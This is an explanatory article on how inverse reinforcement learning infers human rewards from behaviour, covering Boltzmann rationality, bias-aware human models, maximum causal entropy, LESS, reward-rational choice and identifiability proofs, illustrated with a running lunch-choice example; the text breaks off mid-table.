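# Models of human choice in reward inference: Boltzmann rationality, learned biases and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

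## Why inferring what people want requires a model of how they choose

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what the person does. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a machine's goal by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) mentions robots that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Economists use reward inference to predict how people would respond to a policy that no government has tried. In machine learning, most work on the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

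Inferring what people want from what they do requires an extra assumption. People's actions depend on their beliefs and habits as well as their wants, so quite different wants can lead to the same action. The process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, biases included, is the person's planner. A learning machine cannot observe the planner, so it has to use an assumed one, which is its human model. Researchers call a mismatch between the human model and the person's actual planner misspecification.

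### A lunch break in symbols

A hungry office worker at the door is choosing between the canteen downstairs and a noodle bar across the park. Being hungry at the door is the state, meaning the situation in which the worker has to choose, and going to the canteen or to the noodle bar are the available actions. Suppose the canteen meal has a reward of 2, the walk across the park in the rain has a reward of −1, and the noodles have a reward of 4.

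The noodles come a step later than the canteen meal, and people usually care somewhat less about what comes later. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, models this by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the worker can expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the canteen has a Q-value of 2 and the noodle bar has −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy here is to walk to the noodle bar every day. With γ = 0.7, the noodle bar's Q-value drops to 1.8 and the canteen becomes the better choice, although the worker likes noodles as much as before.

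An observer who only copies the policy has no guidance when circumstances change. If the noodle bar moves next door, a record of past lunches doesn't show what the person will choose, but the reward function still does, because the comparison is now 4 against 2, with no walk. Rawat and Rust make the same point with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past purchases could not show how buyers would react to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish consumers want from cars and computed what they would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

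### From choices to a reward function

The observer at the office door sees where the worker goes and none of the numbers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a way to reason back to them:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a reward function R after the observer has seen the choices. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R beforehand. Each remaining factor is the probability that the worker would take action a in state s if R were the true reward function. These factors are the human model, and the choices affect the posterior only through them.

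Multiplying the factors together requires assumptions about people. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify it by assuming that the observed person pursues reward without exploring and follows a policy that does not change over time. Someone new to the neighbourhood who is still trying out lunch places breaks both conditions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods that learn how people fall short of optimal choice still assume a fixed policy.

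The simplest way to fill in the factors is the noiseless model, on which the person always takes a best action:

P(a | s, R) = 1/k if a is one of the k actions with the highest Q-value, and 0 otherwise

(Splitting ties evenly is a convention.) Boltzmann rationality lets people slip, and makes costly slips rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b open to the person, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better ones. For Q-values of 2.6 and 2, the worker chooses the noodle bar half the time at β = 0, about 65% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches the noiseless model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use this limit to connect the two models in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The next section covers economists' and psychologists'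 own justifications for the exponential form.

Both formulas assume that the person's errors have no direction. A bias-aware model gives them one. It replaces the Q-value with Q̃, the value as the biased planner weighs it:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q̃(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q̃(s, b))

For someone who acts from habit, Q̃ is the Q-value plus a bonus for the familiar action. For a short-sighted person, Q̃ might come from a lower discount factor than the person would endorse on reflection. This can lead a worker who would be happier with noodles to choose the canteen on a wet day.

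### Ten lunches and two opposite conclusions

Over ten days the worker picks the canteen (x) eight times and the noodle bar (y) twice. The observer considers only two hypotheses, which keeps the arithmetic short, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Hypothesis 1 is that x is worth 1 more than y, and hypothesis 2 is that y is worth 1 more than x.

The noiseless model gives the record a probability of zero whether x or y is better. It rules out the two trips to the noodle bar if x is better, and the eight canteen lunches if y is better. An observer who added a third hypothesis, that the two are worth exactly the same, would have to accept it, because only a tie would let a noiseless chooser pick each option some of the time.

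Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the worker picks the better place about 73% of the time. Each canteen lunch multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by e (about 2.72), and each noodle lunch divides them by e. Eight canteen lunches and two noodle lunches therefore multiply the odds by e⁶, so the observer favours hypothesis 1 by about 403 to 1.

Now suppose the worker goes to the canteen partly out of habit, and the habit acts like a bonus of 2 on x. On hypothesis 1, the canteen's advantage is 1 + 2 = 3, so the worker should eat there 95% of the time. On hypothesis 2, the advantage is −1 + 2 = 1, so the worker should eat there 73% of the time. The observed 80% is closer to 73%. Canteen lunches are now weak evidence because the worker would mostly eat there on either hypothesis. All eight together favour hypothesis 1 by only 8.3 to 1. The two noodle lunches went against the habit,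 and they favour hypothesis 2 by about 32 to 1. Combining these, the observer prefers hypothesis 2 by about 3.9 to 1.

| Human model | Chance of x on hypothesis 1 | Chance of x on hypothesis 2 | Odds after ten lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 100% | 0% | None: both have probability zero |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73% | 27% | 403 to 1 for hypothesis 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, habit bonus of 2 on x | 95% | 73% | 3.9 to 1 for hypothesis 2 |

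The data are the same in every row, but the conclusion reverses at a habit bonus of about 1.5, which is not extreme. Observing more lunches does not resolve the disagreement. After a hundred lunches with choices in the same proportion, the observer with the plain Boltzmann model favours hypothesis 1 by e⁶⁰ to 1, while the observer who allows for habit favours hypothesis 2 by roughly 750,000 to 1.

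The observer cannot estimate the habit bonus from the lunches alone without further restrictions. Xing (2026) shows why in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, which studies people who compare two options with limited attention. Xing writes the log-odds of their choice as a default term plus attention times the difference in reward. The habit model has this form with attention set to 1. Xing proves that for any assignment of rewards, some set of default terms reproduces the choice probabilities perfectly. Here, 80% canteen lunches means log-odds of about 1.39. A habit bonus of 0.39 fits that figure if the canteen is worth 1 more than the noodle bar, and a bonus of 2.39 fits if it is worth 1 less. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs information from outside the record, such as how the same worker chooses in a city where neither place is familiar.

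### A short history

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the learner receives measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment, and has to find the reward function the agent is optimising. Economists were already studying a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust trace that work through Rust's 1987 extension of McFadden's model from one-off choices to sequences of choices, and they show that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics.

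Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used the noiseless model, under which a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because then no action is better than another. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose the reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies.

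Ramachandran and Amir developed a method that returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. It uses the Boltzmann formula to model the person's choices, so the person can make mistakes. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward function under a prior in which most states carry little reward.

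A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential form to whole routes instead of single actions. They used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. Methods in the style of Ng and Russell need a reward function that makes the observed behavior both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, but real driving is noisy, and often no single reward function does this. In the new model, a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so an odd detour is unlikely but still possible.

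In all of this work, a machine watches a person act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which the person knows the machine is learning and may act to teach it. Around the same time, other researchers began adding biases to the human model, first by hand and later by learning them from data. But most IRL algorithms still assume optimal choice, Boltzmann rationality or a close variant of Boltzmann rationality, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write down a human model free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains, and they ask how much misspecification an algorithm can tolerate.

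### The missing ground truth

That question is hard to settle by experiment because nobody can check an inferred reward function against the true one. As Steinhardt and Evans put it in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, human reward functions "are never directly observed".

Behaviour can be observed, but a system that predicts it well may still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give two examples. In the first, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly, and may well score higher than a system that understands the goal but gets small details wrong. A change of circumstances would at least expose this mistake, because the person would take a short cut if one appeared. In the second, Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even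 if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted to something he does not value predict the same actions across a wide range of situations, so a change of circumstances would not show which is true. But a machine designed to help Bob should offer him cigarettes only if he values smoking.

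Records of behaviour also leave out much of what the person knew. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a machine that assumes they knew would infer that they wanted a walk. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite problem in settings such as healthcare, where an expert may have acted on information missing from the data. A near-optimal decision then looks poor, and the inferred reward function can mislead.

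How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate a skill and using it to learn what a person prefers. A wrong reward function does no harm in the first case as long as the imitation is good, but in the second the reward function is the intended result. Researchers who want to learn preferences have had to work around the missing ground truth, and each workaround changes the question they are answering.

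Mathematicians assume a planner and prove whether unlimited data would single out the true reward function (its identifiability), or how much error a wrong human model can cause in the inferred reward. Their proofs hold for any planner that meets the assumptions, but they cannot establish whether people meet them.

In a simulation, the researcher writes both the reward function and the planner, so they can measure the error directly. They often measure it as regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method this way on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated agent had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered both agents' rewards clearly more accurately than Ng and Russell's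 did, but the test covered only these two kinds of imperfection, both chosen by the researchers.

Researchers who study people observe real planners but don't know their reward function. They can assign participants a goal and treat it as the truth, which works to the extent that participants adopt it. Otherwise, they test how well the model predicts behavior, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi trips held out of the training data. A high score means that the inferred weights reproduce the drivers' routes, but the score would be the same whether a driver avoided the interstate out of dislike or out of habit.

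## Where the Boltzmann model comes from and what it assumes

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a positive number for its desirability, and that people pick each option with a probability equal to its share of the total. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann model, the exponential formula that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes, to this rule. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, Luce's shares are the Boltzmann probabilities. The name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability of each state of a system in a heat bath.

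Luce's rule does not explain why desirability should be exponential in reward. Researchers have since derived the exponential formula from quite different assumptions about how people choose. These assumptions give β different meanings, and only some of them imply that the person makes mistakes.

### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. They formalize this by requiring the person's expected reward to fall short of the best available reward by some amount δ.

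Many patterns of choice can meet such a condition. Suppose the office worker at the door can also get a sandwich from a vending machine, so that the Q-values are 2.6 for noodles, 2 for the canteen and 1 for the sandwich. An average of about 2.23 could come from choosing noodles 38% of the time and the canteen 62%, or noodles 77% and the sandwich 23%. The principle of maximum entropy picks the most spread-out pattern, on the grounds that anything more concentrated would build in information the observer doesn't have. Entropy, the measure of spread, is −Σ P(a) log P(a). Maximising it takes one multiplier (β) for the condition on the average and another (λ) for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

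−log P(a) − 1 + β Q(a) + λ = 0, and so P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) × exp(λ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities sum to 1, it must equal 1 / Σ_b exp(β Q(b)), which completes the Boltzmann formula. At β = 1, the worker has a 57% chance of choosing noodles, 31% the canteen and 12% a sandwich.

On this account β measures how far the person falls short. It is infinite when δ is zero and falls as δ grows, reaching 0 for someone who does only as well as chance and becoming negative for someone who does worse.

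The derivation shows what an observer should assume given a single fact about the person, but it does not describe how people decide. It is also a loose reading of Simon, because a satisficer has no reason to favour the better of two acceptable lunches, whereas a Boltzmann chooser is always more likely to pick the better one.

### A person whose tastes the observer cannot fully see

In the economists' version, the person never makes a mistake. Rawat and Rust write the reward of an action as Q(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a passing taste that the person feels but the observer cannot see, such as a craving for soup. The person takes the action with the highest total. The model assumes the tastes are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (also called the type 1 extreme value distribution) with scale σ. Apart from a shift that affects all actions equally, the probability that a draw falls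 below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)).

Action a wins with a total of t if every other action's total is below t. Multiplying the density of a's total by the probability that the others fall short, and adding up over all values of t, gives

P(a) = ∫ (1/σ) exp(−(t − Q(a))/σ) × exp(−e^(−t/σ) × S) dt, where S = Σ_b exp(Q(b)/σ)

Substituting z = e^(−t/σ) reduces this to exp(Q(a)/σ) × ∫ exp(−zS) dz, with z from 0 to infinity. The integral is 1/S, so the result is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. In this derivation, a high β means that hidden tastes are small compared with the rewards the observer can model, and β does not measure skill.

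The model uses the Gumbel distribution mainly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and note that normally distributed tastes would give no closed-form expression. The standard model also assumes that new tastes are drawn at every step, which would not hold for a craving that lasts all week.

Over several steps, the person knows that later choices will come with tastes of their own, and that it will be possible to pick whatever appeals at the time. Having options ahead is therefore worth something:

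V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V at the next state)

Researchers call these values "soft" because the logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum in the usual definition. Having two equally good options later is worth (log 2)/β more than having one.

### A person for whom thinking is costly

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, begin with what a person would do without thinking, a set of default probabilities p₀(a). Deliberation moves these to new probabilities p(a), at a cost. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps and rises as the outcome becomes less probable. They prove that only a logarithm satisfies all of these conditions. The person then maximises expected reward minus the cost of thinking:

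Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

U(a) is the reward for choosing a, and the same multiplier method as before gives p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(β U(a)). In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), β converts between units of information and units of utility. When β is high, thinking uses up little utility, so the person nearly always finds the best option. At β = 0, the person follows the default p₀.

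The plain Boltzmann formula is the special case in which all the defaults are equal. It therefore assumes that someone who didn't think at all would choose at random. That is an odd assumption about a person who has worked in the same office for years. At β = 1, the habit bonus of 2 that reversed the conclusion about the ten lunches is equivalent to a default of 88% for the canteen.

This account seems to require a person who can't fully work out the best lunch to solve a harder problem, finding the ideal trade-off between reward and thought. Ortega and Braun answer that the person only needs to consider options at random, remember the best so far and stop when time runs out. The number of options considered then plays the role of β. They prove that the choice probabilities from this procedure and from the Boltzmann model converge exponentially fast as that number grows. But both also converge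 on the best option, so the result gives little assurance that they agree when someone considers only two or three lunches.

How a machine should help someone depends on which derivation applies. Suppose the worker eats in the canteen although noodles have the higher Q-value. If this was a mistake, the machine should suggest noodles. If it was a passing taste, the machine should leave the worker alone. If thinking the choice through took too much effort, the machine could take over the decision. The choice probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the machine cannot tell them apart from a record of single choices.

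### Why β and the size of the reward cannot be separated

Taking the ratio of two Boltzmann probabilities gives

log(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (Q(a) − Q(b))

The observed choices determine the left side of the equation, and so only the product of β and the reward gap. The worker who chooses noodles 95% of the time with a gap of 0.6 and a β of 5 would do the same with a gap of 3 and a β of 1. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, even with soft values, so an observer cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. If β could be negative, the observer couldn't even distinguish a worker who likes noodles from one who dislikes them and reliably picks the worse option.

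Researchers usually fix β at 1 or fix the size of the reward. This is often harmless, since multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. It also doesn't affect ratios between rewards, because β cancels. Ziebart and colleagues used such ratios to express their taxi drivers' penalties in seconds, with interstate driving at 65 miles per hour as the reference. For example, passing from one road segment to the next carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds.

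The convention matters when a machine compares how strongly two people want something, or weighs a person's reward against an outside burden such as the nuisance of asking. The convention also assumes one β for every situation. If the worker chooses more carelessly when tired, a model with a single β will make the worker's preferences look weaker than they are. Skalse and Abate prove results about how an incorrect β affects the inferred reward.

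### Choosing actions, choosing routes, and luck

The exponential can be applied to single actions or, as Ziebart and colleagues did, to whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). The two methods can give the same route different probabilities, even when every route is equally good.

Suppose the canteen serves one dish and the noodle bar across the park serves two, ramen and udon. Each of the three lunches has a total reward of 2, β is 1 and there is no discounting. When the exponential applies to actions with ordinary Q-values, going to the canteen and crossing the park both have a value of 2. The worker crosses half the time and then splits evenly between ramen and udon, so the canteen lunch has a probability of 1/2 and each noodle dish has a probability of 1/4. When the exponential applies to trajectories, each lunch has a probability of 1/3, so the worker crosses two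 thirds of the time.

Ziebart and colleagues regard the action version as flawed because it suffers from label bias. It divides probability among the alternatives at each junction rather than among whole routes, so equally good routes can have different probabilities, and the best route may not be the most probable. They compared the action and trajectory versions on 7,403 held-out taxi trips. The most likely route under the trajectory version shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3% for the action version. It matched at least 90% of the actual route on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4%. These gains are small, though statistically significant, and a model that picked the fastest route reached 72.4% shared distance.

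The road network in that test contained no chance events. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated reward by its probability, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the approximation makes the modelled person seek risks, because a trajectory's score becomes its reward plus the logarithm of its probability. Chance has a large effect if the noodle bar opens at random only half the time, with each noodle dish worth 4 and a wasted trip worth 0. Ramen on an open day then scores 4 − 0.7 = 3.3, well above the canteen's 2, as if the worker could make the bar open at a penalty of 0.7.

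Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which rewards randomness in the person's actions, given what the person knows at the time, but not randomness in the world. Its solution uses the soft values defined above, so crossing the park has a soft value of ½ × (4 + log 2) + ½ × 0 ≈ 2.35. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy is nearly the same as the economists' model with hidden tastes.

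| Version of the Boltzmann model | Chance of crossing the park, bar always open | Chance of crossing the park, bar open half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, ordinary Q-values | 50% | 50% |
| Whole trajectories | 67% | 88% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 67% | 59% |

For the same reason, an observer who infers rewards from behaviour gets different values from each version of the model. If the worker crosses the park on half of all days and the bar is open half the time, the observer infers that a noodle dish is worth 4 under the action version, 3.3 under the causal version and 1.9 under the trajectory version.

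In another variant, *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses Q-values that account for the person's own later mistakes, whereas ordinary Q-values assume perfect choices from the next step on. A person who expects to make mistakes has a reason to avoid states where mistakes lose a lot of reward. In a paper, "Boltzmann rationality" may refer to any of these models.

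### Comparisons, corrections and instructions

People also reveal what they want by correcting a machine, answering its questions or telling it what to do. Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to such feedback under the name reward-rational choice. A researcher has to specify the set of options the person was choosing from, and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour. The person then chooses option c with probability

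P(c | r) = exp(β × average reward of the behaviours c stands for) / (the same expression summed over all options)

In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, and each stands for itself. The Boltzmann model then becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in reward. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, the options are all the pushes the person could have made, and each push stands for the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the arm's new position. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen a path that stops at that point over the path the robot was about to follow.

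The set of options matters when a robot interprets an instruction. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with the robot standing still. Suppose the person wants either the dry route (worth 3, with standing still worth 0) or standing still (worth 3, with the dry route worth 0). The instruction permits both behaviours, so its average reward is 1.5 in either case, and taken literally it is no evidence of which one the person wants. But the person could also have said "stay where you are". At β = 1, someone who wants the dry route picks the sentence about water 82% of the time, compared with 18% for someone who wants the robot to stand still, so the robot should take the dry route.

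With several kinds of feedback, the machine multiplies the probabilities together, using a separate β for each kind. The βs can no longer be absorbed into the scale of the reward, because their ratios determine how much each kind of feedback counts, so researchers have to estimate them from people's behaviour. The machine can also learn from which kind of feedback the person chose. For example, a robot can infer more from being switched off if the person could have nudged it instead.

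Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the set of options is implicit, nobody observes it, and a researcher who assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward.

### The duplicate-option objection

The Boltzmann formula is especially sensitive to that set. The ratio P(a)/P(b) above depends only on a and b, so adding a third option can never change the odds between them. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In the usual form of the objection, which *Debreu’s choice model* retells, a traveller likes a car and a blue bus equally and so chooses each with probability 1/2. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The traveller should still take the car half the time and split the other half between the buses. But Luce's rule keeps the odds between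 the car and the blue bus even, so all three options have a probability of 1/3, and adding more repainted buses would push the car's probability towards zero.

The economists' derivation goes wrong here because it assumes that hidden tastes are independent, but a traveller who is tired of buses today is tired of both colours. Ortega and Braun can get the sensible answer by setting the defaults to 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. They note that a change in the set of options may change both the defaults and β, but the modeller still has to specify how.

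The objection also complicates the case against label bias. If ramen and udon are nearly identical, Debreu's reasoning supports probabilities of 1/2 for the canteen meal and 1/4 for each noodle dish, and the trajectory version is wrong to assign equal thirds. If ramen and udon differ from each other as much as they do from the canteen meal, equal thirds seem better. Neither version distinguishes these cases, because neither includes a measure of similarity.

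Bobu and colleagues add one. Robots choose among continuous paths, where almost every path has near copies, and some regions are much more crowded than others. Their model, called LESS, divides each trajectory's exponential by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, itself included:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory, R is its reward, and the similarity s falls from 1 for trajectories with identical features towards 0 for very different ones. Features are measured properties such as length or distance from an obstacle. With one route on the left and two identical routes on the right, the divisors are 1, 2 and 2, and the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the similarity between the right-hand routes is 0.5, the probabilities become about 43%, 29% and 29%.

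Bobu and colleagues tested the model by showing people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short routes, and 47.5% chose the left one. A second group of 37 people saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that 23% would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

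This is decent evidence against the plain model, but with 37 people, many alternatives remain possible. The predictions also assume that all the participants had the same preferences. If about half of them firmly preferred the left, extra routes on the right would hardly have affected them, and a Boltzmann model with a separate reward function for each person could also fit the result.

Because of crowding, reward inference with the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many near copies and too much from one with few. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind of simulated person, the model that the person followed, whether LESS or Boltzmann, recovered the true reward better than the other.

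Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. A robot cannot list every possible path, so it works with a random sample. The researchers measured how much the inferred reward changed from one sample to another. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model from single demonstrations when the samples held 100 paths or fewer, and the difference disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attribute this to a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominating its inference every time. The test measured only consistency, and this effect would make the model's answers consistent whether or not they were correct.

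## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

If the observer has the right human model and unlimited data, anything it still cannot infer about the reward function is information the behaviour does not contain. Even then, most reward functions are not identifiable, but how much that matters depends on what the observer wants to use the inferred reward function for.

### When the observer knows the planner

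Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave Boltzmann behaviour the same, for an observer who knows β, the discount factor and the environment. One of them is potential shaping. It gives every state s a score Φ(s), with a score of 0 for states where everything ends, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

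R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, every score except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's score remains. Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s). Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so they do not change.

For the office worker with γ = 0.9, the rewards were 2 for the canteen, −1 for the walk in the rain and 4 for the noodles. Shaping with a score of 4 for the noodle bar and 0 for the door changes the reward for the walk to −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and the reward for the noodles to 4 − 4 = 0, but the Q-values at the door are still 2.6 for the walk and 2 for the canteen. The observer therefore cannot tell a worker who puts up with rain to get noodles from one who loves rain and gets nothing from noodles. Watching the worker at the noodle bar doesn't help, because shaping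 also lowers the reward for leaving hungry from 0 to −4, so eating is still better by 4.

The other change, S′-redistribution, applies when an action has uncertain results. It moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. Suppose the noodle bar opens at random half the time, and arriving is worth 4 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, for an average of 2. The average would also be 2 if arriving were worth L when the bar is open and 4 − L when it is closed, for any number L. A worker who has to set off without knowing whether the bar is open would behave the same way with any of these rewards.

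Neither change matters if the machine only has to find the best policy for the same environment, because all the compatible reward functions have the same best policy there. Both can matter when the environment changes. If the noodle bar begins to open every day, crossing the park is worth L, which could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. If an action's chances of leading to each next state differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some compatible reward function gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is no longer possible, but shaping can still mislead. For example, an observer who has concluded that noodles are worth 0 will expect the worker to ignore a noodle counter that opens beside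 the door.

Error-free behaviour reveals even less. A worker who always walks to the noodle bar shows that he prefers it to the canteen, but the gap in reward could be 0.6 or 600. If a Boltzmann worker with β = 1 goes there 65% of the time, we can infer that the gap is 0.6, because the rate of mistakes depends on the strength of the preference. Skalse and colleagues caution, in discussing comparisons, that such results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, so this estimate of the gap is only as reliable as the exponential formula.

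Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose someone asks the worker to choose between just the walk across the park and nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the worker picks the walk 27% of the time if it is worth −1 and 93% of the time if it is worth 2.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparing complete lunch trips would not distinguish the two explanations, because shaping changes the total reward of every path from the door by the same amount.

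Economists have known the shaping result for a long time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the result comes from the model, so a better estimator can't avoid it. Researchers therefore add a normalisation, commonly by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. If leaving hungry is worth 0 everywhere, noodles must be worth 4, which rules out the rain-lover. But if the worker does mind leaving hungry, the normalisation gives the wrong reward function, which still fits the data just as well.

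Economists also face more unknowns. Rawat and Rust describe the task as recovering the person's discount factor γ and beliefs along with the reward. A worker with γ = 0.9 who values the walk at −1 makes exactly the same choices as one with γ = 0.7 who values it at −0.2.

### People whose preferences change as time passes

All these results assume exponential discounting, with the same factor γ for every step of delay. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start,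 so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

Such a person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises, while a naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person predicts that they would go home, so they never join. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann model for each type. For naive and sophisticated people, they prove that behaviour determines the reward function up to an adapted form of potential shaping.

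This ambiguity resembles the exponential case, but it does harm even in an unchanged environment. Suppose the office worker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so that a reward one step away counts half. Crossing the park is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1 and the canteen is worth 2, so with β = 1 the worker eats in the canteen 73% of the time. A second worker, who values the walk at 1, the noodles at 0 and leaving hungry at −4, would do the same. A machine designed to help them choose as if they had γ = 0.9 should recommend noodles to the first worker and the canteen to the second, because crossing would be worth 2.6 to the first and 1 to the second, while the canteen is still worth 2 to both.

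Skalse and Abate prove a result that holds in nearly every environment where episodes have a maximum length. If the person's discount for the first step of delay differs from γ, then for every true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The proof doesn't establish how often an algorithm would settle on the misleading reward function, which depends on the prior.

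### When the observer does not know the planner

More varied observations would narrow the ambiguity described so far. For example, a noodle counter beside the door would show what the worker thinks of noodles when no walk is involved. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies an ambiguity that remains however many environments the observer sees.

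In these proofs, a planner p is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so further watching would add nothing. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The observer's task is to identify the right p and R from π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

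They also construct three pairs that fit any policy, such as that of a worker who eats in the canteen on wet days and at the noodle bar on dry ones.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine that served this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
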